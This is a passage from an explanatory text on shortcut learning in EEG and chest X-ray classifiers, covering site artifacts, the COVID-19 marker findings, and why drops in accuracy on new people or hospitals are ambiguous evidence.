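| The day | Drying gel, cap position, that day's mood or tiredness | A fixed task order, a person's habits, identity when each person has only one label |
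| The recording device | Amplifier noise, the electrical behaviour of particular electrodes | Eye and muscle activity |
| The task's layout or order | Cue position, screen crowding, time on task | Frowning or jaw tension that comes with effort |
| The hospital or laboratory | Local equipment, staff routines, the local mix of patients | Practices that most sites share |

These entries are expectations, and in practice the changes overlap. A new laboratory usually brings new people and new equipment, so researchers can't tell from a loss of accuracy there which of them mattered. To identify the cause, they have to change one thing at a time, ideally starting with the artifact they consider most likely.

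### X-rays from other hospitals

Medical datasets can reveal, in unexpected ways, where a patient was treated. Brookshire and colleagues describe a data-mining competition in which patients' ID numbers helped to predict breast cancer, perhaps because the organisers had merged records from several institutions. A classifier that used the ID numbers would do well on new patients from the same institutions but probably fail elsewhere.

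Early COVID-19 classifiers failed in a similar way. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays, with the COVID-19 and comparison images drawn from different collections. The AUC was above 0.99 on new images from the same collections but fell to between 0.70 and 0.76 on images from other hospitals. The attribution maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also image edges and text markers. The researchers confirmed the markers' influence by swapping them. Testing on images from other hospitals revealed the problem, and the attribution maps suggested a possible cause.

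Those classifiers date from the first year of the pandemic, when researchers had to use whatever images they could find. But lung-masking experiments by Sourget and colleagues showed in 2024 that the problem isn't limited to hastily assembled data.

DeGrave and colleagues also warned that good performance at a new hospital would not have shown that their classifiers avoided shortcuts, since some shortcuts work at many hospitals. If staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a network can detect severe illness from signs of the machine, and it will stay accurate at any hospital that does the same.

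### What a drop in accuracy means

A drop in accuracy on new people is often taken as a sign that the classifier relied on an artifact. It can also happen when the classifier uses only genuine signal, because brains differ. Suppose that theta power rises with workload in 70% of people and falls in the other 30%, and that a classifier that knows a person's direction is right 90% of the time. On familiar people it scores 90%. On new people it has to assume the more common direction, which is right 90% of the time for 70% of them and 10% of the time for the rest:

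$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

Accuracy falls by 24 points although no artifact is involved. Suppose a second classifier detects glances towards a cue, which everyone makes in 90% of trials. It would score about 90% on both familiar and new people. A researcher who chose the classifier with the higher accuracy on new people would pick the one that relies on an artifact.

Results from new sessions and sites are ambiguous in the same way. People get better at a task with practice, so a 2-back may be less demanding in the third session than in the first. A classifier that measured workload correctly would then disagree with the labels, which record only the task. Another hospital may see patients with milder disease, which is harder to detect on any X-ray.

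Testing only a few people adds further uncertainty, even if each person supplies many samples. If Askari and colleagues held out six of their 30 drivers, and accuracy varied between drivers with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for average accuracy would extend about 10 points either way. Rotating the held-out group until every driver had been tested would give a more precise estimate.

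Researchers can test whether a drop in accuracy on new people comes from real differences between people. They give the classifier some labelled recordings from each new person, then test it on that person's recordings from another day, with the tasks in a different order. If accuracy recovers, the classifier has found a pattern that is stable within each person, which signal drift or memorising particular moments in a recording can't easily explain. The pattern may still come from facial muscles rather than the brain, because a person who frowns at hard problems in one session will probably frown at them in another.
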